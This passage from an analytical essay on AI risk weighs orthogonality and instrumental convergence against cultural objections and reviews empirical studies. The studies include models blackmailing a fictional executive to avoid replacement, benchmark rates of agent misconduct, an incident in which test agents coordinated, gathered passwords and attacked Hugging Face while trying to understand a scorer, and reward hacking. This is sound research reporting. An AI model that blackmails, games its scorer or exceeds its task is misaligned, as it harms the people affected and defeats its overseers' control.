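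Turner and colleagues were partly responding to Yann LeCun and others who had attributed worries about power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. Their proof uses no human psychology and does not depend on what the agent is made of or who built it. A reader in Lagos or Kyoto can check it as easily as one in Oregon. The proof cannot establish that any actual AI system resembles the agent it describes, but that is a question about machines that experiments on them can help answer.

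### Whose idea of intelligence?

A critic could still object that the concepts in these arguments carry cultural assumptions. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have long used the idea of intelligence to justify power. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate for themselves, and colonial officials and eugenicists later ranked whole populations by their supposed intelligence. Cave suggests that people who believe superior intelligence entitles them to dominate others will naturally fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

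He is probably right about some of the fear, and his account fits with Syed Mustafa Ali's view that the fear belongs to people who could lose a position of power. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The argument would still work if "skill at finding means" replaced the word in all six steps. It doesn't require anyone to admire the skill or think that it confers a right to rule.

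People outside Europe also studied how to achieve goals. Kautilya's *Arthashastra*, an Indian manual of statecraft about two thousand years old, teaches rulers how to use spies, alliances and taxes to get what they want. Kautilya ranks wealth and power above virtue and pleasure because virtue and pleasure depend on them. This is very close to instrumental convergence, since a king needs a full treasury whether he wants to be good or to enjoy himself.

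Cave's history is more damaging to the idea that a machine much cleverer than people could take control of them. Someone brought up to believe that the most intelligent naturally rule may accept that idea too quickly. The cleverest people seldom run countries. The people who run them usually have money, soldiers or the trust of millions, and can give orders to people cleverer than themselves.

Defenders can avoid the problem by defining capability as the ability to achieve goals in the real world, including winning people's trust and getting money. But then they need to show that engineers will build something with that ability, and success at solving mathematics problems is only weak evidence of that. The disagreement is reasonable, and facts about what AI systems can do will settle more of it than the history of the word.

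### A self with fixed goals

Most Buddhists deny that anybody has a lasting self. In one dialogue, the monk Nagasena tells King Milinda that "person", like "chariot", is a name for an arrangement of parts. If the argument about AI assumed a separate self that clings to its existence, it would look parochial from this point of view.

Bostrom makes no such assumption. He points out that software agents could copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds, so that a population of them might be more of a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. The pursuit of a goal would continue through these changes. This view is much further from Descartes than Krikke supposes, and nearer to the Buddhist teaching that craving continues from moment to moment, and causes great suffering, without any self that craves.

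The assumption that the goals stay fixed is less secure. Tarsney, like most people who work on the subject formally, assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the claim that anything sufficiently optimized must behave this way. People do not, and Bostrom gives the example of somebody who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake.

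The 2025 paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. Being rational about means requires us to take the steps our goals call for. Suppose a woman plans to climb a mountain and one morning no longer wants to. She trained while she had the goal and had no reason to train once she gave it up, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had. On this view, changing a goal is not a failure of rationality.

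Defenders of goal preservation can reply that the agent's goals before the change are the ones that matter. A person who loves her family and knows what heroin does has a good reason to refuse it today, because she cares today about how she will treat them next year. A machine that wanted paperclips and foresaw that its engineers would alter its goals would be in a similar position. The reply works for changes that an agent foresees and could prevent, but the objection still holds for unforeseen changes. If the objection succeeded completely, engineers could expect less resistance when they corrected a system, though the argument that a machine would seek resources would be unaffected.

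Neither side appeals to a culture. One of the paper's co-authors told a reader on LessWrong that the paper does not assume moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. The co-author's point was that people who argue for instrumental convergence cannot assume it either.

### Whether extinction is bad

Calling extinction a risk assumes that it would be bad. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that there are some arguments for regarding the end of humanity as the ethically best solution, though they do not advocate it. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer asked whether the human race would continue if people had children from pure reason alone. He admired Indian thought, but most people in those traditions did not want everyone killed. The first precept of Buddhism forbids taking life,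 and the Qur'an compares killing one innocent person to killing all humankind.

Non-Western traditions also have their own reasons to think extinction worse than the deaths it would involve. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, called having no descendants the worst failure of a child's duty, since nobody would be left to honour the ancestors. On that view, extinction would end every family line and wrong the dead as well as the living. Longtermists reach a similar conclusion by counting the people who might otherwise have lived. The argument about AI doesn't depend on either view, because almost any moral outlook condemns killing everyone alive.

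### Would a wiser machine be kinder?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim most often suspected of being Western. In many cultures people expect great wisdom to make a person good, and they could easily see the paperclip maximizer as a peculiarly modern and rather joyless idea of a mind.

Many Western philosophers have also linked reason with goodness. Plato has Socrates argue that nobody who knows what is better willingly does what is worse. Kant thought the moral law binds every rational being, not only humans, and Müller and Cannon credit him with the view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. In China, Mencius said that anybody who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and concluded that compassion is part of human nature and needs only cultivation. The Indian monk Shantideva, writing around the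 eighth century, derived compassion from insight, arguing that if no self owns my pain, I have no reason to relieve only mine.

Other thinkers in the same traditions separated cleverness from goodness. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Xunzi, who disagreed with Mencius, thought people were born selfish and became good only through training. He wrote that anybody in the street can understand what is right and could become a sage, but many never will because they are unwilling. He agrees with Hume only in part, since he believed that the mind can overrule desire.

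The *Zhuangzi*, another Chinese classic, has a better illustration. Somebody asks Robber Zhi whether thieves have principles. He answers that of course they do, since it takes wisdom to know whether a job will succeed, courage to go in first, and benevolence to share the loot fairly. The story is a satire of Confucians, and its point is that every skill a sage has would also be useful to a thief.

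Buddhists and Confucians who link wisdom with goodness need not disagree with Bostrom, because by intelligence he meant the ability to achieve goals. In Buddhist stories, the Buddha's cousin Devadatta gained supernatural powers through meditation but had no wisdom, and he tried to kill the Buddha with a boulder. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI, makes the same distinction, defining intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom as the ability to decide whether and how to pursue it. Mencius's confidence was about human beings, who he believed had received a compassionate heart from heaven, so a reader who agreed with him would have no reason to expect the same of a machine.

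Kant's view would give more reassurance that a superintelligent machine would be good, because he was writing about reason wherever it occurs. So the strongest historical support for this idea comes from a Western philosopher.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. Intelligence that evolved this way involves values from the start, and the paper concludes that scenarios which completely separate intelligence from values are highly unrealistic. This may well be true of animals. Bostrom also expects an evolved alien to care about food, injury and its offspring, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

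The objection is also less reassuring than it sounds, because evolved values include survival and competition for resources. It applies best to language models, which learn from the writing of evolved beings and may pick up their kindness along with their vices. Bostrom similarly allowed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, but they argue that the two can't be combined in one argument because they use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in every respect and would let an AI reflect on its goals as people do. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal.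 An AI with only instrumental intelligence would be like the best Go programs, which beat every human player but are not dangerous.

A Go program would have to reason about things outside the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version that works out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a system that can work this out should be unable to recognize that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a small child, for example, can see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

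Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could think about all these things, but its present goal would be its only standard for deciding whether to change that goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal.

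Häggström describes one way a paperclip maximizer might adopt a new goal concerning ecosystems. A stronger machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find, but promises a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's highest mountain if the maximizer changes its goal. The maximizer agrees because this will produce more paperclips. If it switched only because it saw that ecosystems were worthier, he says, then maximizing paperclips had never been its real goal.

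This reply is convincing up to a point, but it depends on what moral words mean. If "better" means "better by the agent's own goals", the Go program makes no mistake when it sees nothing wrong with killing people. But it is missing something if there are moral truths that hold for everyone. Häggström leaves this question open. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths or feel moved by them. For example, it could know that murder breaks the Ten Commandments and treat this only as a fact about what a book says.

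Müller and Cannon would need to show that every sufficiently general AI would revise its goals, and revise them for the better, since a single powerful exception could cause a catastrophe. They have a good point about real systems, though. Häggström thinks people revise their goals partly because they have never been clear about them, and the same may be true of a language model trained on millions of human authors. Such a system would be easier than a paperclip maximizer to talk out of a bad goal, but also easier to talk into one. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

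### How far the means converge

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the other main claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, so that she is no more likely to favour one possible future than another. In any single choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either. He finds that Sia has no general tendency to protect her life, improve her mind, develop technology or gather resources.

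He does find three weaker tendencies. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. The last need not amount to wanting to survive. It does in the example of the machine that can switch itself off, because there carrying on is the only way to have a choice. But a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might let its owners scrap it for a faster one.

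Gallow also distinguishes between whether more resources would be useful to Sia and whether she would pursue them, two questions that people tend to confuse. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, spending time on taking over the world would delay her. Gallow concludes that the three tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome.

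In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the related argument that Bostrom's claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts supports a dangerous kind of convergence. Turner's theorem largely avoids this difficulty because it concerns only which actions earn the most reward, but it relies on strong assumptions.

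Tarsney answers Gallow with a qualified defence. He defines power in several ways, all based on what an agent can bring about, and proves that power in each sense is useful to some extent for most goals. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if an agent were offered either a bank or a biology laboratory, we could not say which would give it more power, so the general usefulness of power would not help us predict its choice.

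The prediction is more reliable when one of the options is absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have everything the bank and the laboratory offered and more, so few goals would lead it to refuse that power. The argument is therefore most reliable in the extreme case that sceptics find hardest to believe, and least reliable for the limited AI agents that companies sell today. Much depends on whether any AI system will ever have the chance to gain that much power.

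An AI system could also seek power without killing everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which compete for power without wiping out all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. An AI system with even a slight concern for human beings might spare them if doing so required little sacrifice. Whether it would have that concern depends on its final goals, which nobody can infer from its intelligence.

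### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers defend this modest claim and then treat it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair. Very few of the possible arrangements of a pile of bricks are houses, but we can infer little from this about what a builder will make. Similarly, we can infer little from the range of possible AIs about which ones people will build.

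Gallow raises the same problem but sets it aside for the sake of argument. He says that if engineers train Sia for a task, she may be much more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind might want. The random draw represents complete ignorance of her goals, but engineers would know something about them. Which column of the table above is closest to the truth depends on how well engineers can choose a system's goals and how many options it will have when it acts on them.

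Upbringing and temperament probably matter most at this point. Someone who expects strangers to be decent may assume an unknown mind is fairly harmless until it proves otherwise, while a warier person may take precautions from the start. Gallow thinks the dangers of AI are hard to identify "from the armchair", and that understanding them better will take less speculation and more careful empirical work.

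## What AI systems do, and whether they learned it from stories

Surveys measure how people feel about AI, and stories show what their authors imagined. The behaviour of an AI system is a different kind of evidence because it is distinct from the attitudes of the people observing it. If a program sends a threatening email, an engineer in Osaka who loves robots and an engineer in San Francisco who dreads them will find the same email in the log. Culture can still influence which tests researchers design and how they describe the results, so one researcher may call a behaviour "self-preservation" while another calls it autocomplete.

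Most of the recent tests concern agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and carry out a long task without asking a person to approve each step.

### Blackmail at a made-up company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers, including DeepSeek in China. Each model managed email at an invented company, where the messages showed that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan, up to 96 per cent of the time according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent of runs.

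The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, so the figures do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This is evidence against the objection that the models recognized a test and played along, though what a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of them.

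Academics also have doubts about Anthropic's small set of scenarios. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, call them "highly synthetic and contrived" and offer 35 of their own. The new scenarios cover seven kinds of workplace, including finance, healthcare and law. In each, an agent has a few simple tasks and, while reading its messages, comes across a threat to itself, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to mislead the people in charge. Nobody points these out to the agent, and there is no urgent deadline. Zhang and colleagues ran ten models through every scenario 25 times, then repeated the tests without the threat, without the opportunity, and without both. Another language model judged the results.

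| Model | Developer | Both (%) | Opportunity only (%) | Threat only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 54.6 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 33.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 18.5 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 14.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
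| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 12.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The developer's country explains very little of the difference between these models. American models range from almost never misbehaving to misbehaving most of the time, and the only Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, falls between them. One model cannot represent a country, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so it is older than its rivals. Galton's problem applies here too, because DeepSeek-R1 is not culturally independent of the American models. DeepSeek has said that it trained an earlier model on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Chinese text, so its models have probably learned from much of the same text as the American ones.

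The results also fit poorly with the usual film plot, in which a machine acts because its survival is threatened. Most of the models misbehaved more when they had only an opportunity than when they faced only a threat, which looks more like opportunism than self-defence. The two smallest OpenAI models behaved slightly worse without the threat than with it.

Some of the rates are probably too high because the judge often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, though it agreed substantially with a human expert who marked 105 of the responses. Zhang and colleagues also based their five types of threat on Bostrom's list of five means that serve almost any goal. They tested no other types, so the results can't confirm that the list is the right one.

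*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Anthropic's study, describes four new kinds of failure in leading models: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. Few novels or films about AI have plots like these. A model that helps with fraud may even be obeying too readily rather than rebelling.

### The attack on Hugging Face

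In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and no researcher had scripted the events. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

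OpenAI let three outsiders study what had happened, and their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, an American organization that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning.

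The agents had worked out how to get the hidden data without doing the task, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check. The attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

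- **Information about the scorer, or access to it:** 97 agents
- **A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts:** 89
- **Shared infrastructure or passwords:** 66
- **Exploring whatever turned up:** 44
- **An assignment from another agent:** 25
- **Resetting the software they had to attack:** 25
- **Helping other agents:** 21

For about 60 of the agents, understanding the scorer was the main reason. The listed reasons don't include hostility to people or a wish for freedom. METR did not have time to check in detail how the agents were sorted, and an agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does.

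Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, either by running experiments that would probably wreck their task or by submitting it early. One message told an agent to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Several of them believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Unlike HAL in *2001*, who kills to avoid disconnection, these agents were willing to give up their own survival. They also collected passwords and access to other people's computers on a large scale. This combination is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts for agents whose goal can still be achieved without them, although the theory was about agents far more capable than these.

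The agents often recognized that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was not within its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because the activity was malicious, and a third stopped a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

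This incident is less open to the criticism that the scenario was artificial, because the agents broke into a real company's computers. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and some had been given an impossible task, so the incident is little evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

The language of the messages owes something to fiction and games. "Permadeath" is a gaming term for a character's permanent death, and the agents called themselves a "collective", like the Borg in *Star Trek*. This leaves open whether human writing also supplied the behaviour.

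### How a story could become a habit

Companies usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, the company rewards helpful and harmless answers and discourages others.

Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about AI, including novels, film summaries, news reports and research papers on how AI could go wrong. To predict these texts, a model has to learn what the AIs in them tend to do. If somebody later tells the model that it is an AI assistant and that its owners are about to shut it down, it continues the text in the way its training makes likely. If the AIs in the training texts usually fight back in that position, the model may fight back too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

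The older form of the cultural argument was that Western stories led people to expect a machine revolt. The strongest new form is that AI systems learned rebellious behaviour from those stories, so researchers who find it in a laboratory are observing behaviour that came from their own culture's fiction.

Anthropic now accepts a version of the claim that AI systems learn bad behaviour from stories. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's view that the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought the model had "most likely learned" some of its bad behaviour from science fiction. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic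 because it places the original fault in other people's writing, but the company also admitted that its post-training at the time had done nothing to correct the problem.

Anthropic's evidence comes largely from its attempts to stop its models from misbehaving, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training a model on scenarios resembling the blackmail test brought the blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Teaching it the principles behind good behaviour worked better. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that misconduct could be reduced by more than a factor of three by giving a model fictional stories about a well-behaved AI together with documents about Anthropic's "constitution", a long statement of the values its models should have. Anthropic reports that none of its models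 since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anybody in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who do not work for Anthropic, found almost no misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their own scenarios.

Good stories could fix a model's bad behavior even if bad stories didn't cause it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. To find the cause, researchers had to change the text a model is trained on from the beginning.

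### Taking the stories out

Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with small models, each of which learned from about 550 billion tokens of English text. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds such as HAL, about 9 per cent of the web text, with other documents. Two more models read the ordinary text with about 1 per cent artificial documents added, including news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's artificial documents showed AIs making harmful choices, and the other's showed AIs behaving well under pressure.

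The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The harmful action always had some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents described situations like those in one set of questions but not the other, to test whether what the models had learned carried over.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
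|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the writing about AI reduced harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that such writing has an effect. Adding more stories of harmful AIs had a much smaller effect, an increase of six points that did not carry over to the other questions and disappeared after post-training. The model trained on those stories then did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Some of the damage lasted only when the researchers added the harmful documents late in training. Adding examples of AIs behaving well had by far the largest effect, and most of it survived post-training.

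The 31 per cent left after the removal doesn't have to come from something other than culture. Each question had only two answers, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one half the time. The ordinary model's 45 per cent is close to guessing, and a model that has read almost nothing about AI may have little idea what an AI assistant ought to do. The experiment shows that models can learn good or bad conduct from what people write about AI, but it can't show how much of a commercial model's conduct comes from stories.

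The study also does not show that fiction is to blame. The removed documents included technical papers and news reports as well as novels, and the researchers took their test questions from sources such as AI safety articles, podcasts and textbooks. The most relevant influence could be writing by people who warn about AI, many of whom drew their arguments from mathematics and economics. Their warnings may have helped to cause some of the behaviour they described.

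Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far behind the best ones, and that choosing between two answers is much simpler than acting in the world. Because all their models learned from English text, the study cannot show whether Western writing has an effect that Japanese or Chinese writing lacks. Researchers do not seem to have run the most direct test, which would put the same model through the same scenario in several languages. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model might behave worse in Swahili if its developers did most of their safety training in English, and what a model learned about HAL in English may also affect its answers in Korean.

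Training separate models would be a cleaner test. Researchers could train one small model on English text alone, one on Japanese and one on Chinese, then give all three the same dilemmas in translation. If Western stories are the problem and Japanese stories are kinder to robots, the Japanese model should make fewer harmful choices than the English one. However, its training text would probably include darker stories such as *Phoenix* and *Neon Genesis Evangelion* as well as *Doraemon*.

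### Cheating without language

Systems never trained on text also pursue a score in ways their makers did not intend. The best-known cases are old, and the systems were tiny compared with today's. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, selecting those that moved fastest, and some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. In 2013 Tom Murphy, an American programmer, wrote a program that learned to play video games from recordings of a person playing. When it was about to lose at *Tetris*, it paused the game and left it paused.

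OpenAI published a similar case in 2016. It trained a system to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to be grasping an object, in the eyes of its human judges, when it was not.

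None of these systems could have got the idea from *Frankenstein*. People set a measurable target as a stand-in for what they wanted, and in training the systems learned to reach the target without doing what people wanted. That is enough to produce the problem Norbert Wiener warned about, a machine that pursues the wrong purpose. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were language models, so they could have learned from such stories, but their focus on the scorer was closer to the boat's behaviour than to Skynet's.

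The old cases are weaker evidence about the most dramatic behaviour. The *Tetris* program had no information about its owner or his ability to switch it off. No system without language has ever blackmailed anybody, because blackmail requires some understanding of secrets and shame, which models get from human writing. So human writing probably supplies many of the means for such behaviour, even where the tendency to cheat comes from the training itself.

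### If the stories are to blame

The Next Web (2026) explains the blackmail tests without assuming that the model really had goals. In this account, the model had learned a pattern from stories about cornered AIs and repeated it because the test resembled those stories. This explanation could be entirely right, but it would make little difference to the executive who received the threat. As with the deceptive models that Krikke discussed, a model that convincingly imitates a rebellious AI could be as hard to stop as one that really rebels.

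In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour and all withdraw their money. Those who reach the bank too late lose their savings wherever the rumour came from. Similarly, if AI systems have learned from Western fiction to rebel, the fear of AI is cultural in origin and the danger is real. Neither Jan Krikke nor his opponents usually consider this possibility.

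People sometimes treat the blackmail tests as confirmation of instrumental convergence, and the objection does weaken that use of the evidence. If the models were copying characters from fiction, the tests reveal little about agents in general, and the theory has to rely on other support.

If AI systems learned harmful behaviour from text, it would probably be easier to change than if it followed from having goals at all. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents amounting to about 1 per cent of the training text made a large difference, and the models lost only 2 to 4 percentage points on average in tests of general ability. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered the harmful action and decided against it. Adding the helpful documents worked better than removing the subject from the training text, so people who fear that talk of AI catastrophe could bring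 it about have little reason to oppose such talk.

Earlier research had found that a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated ways. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent this.
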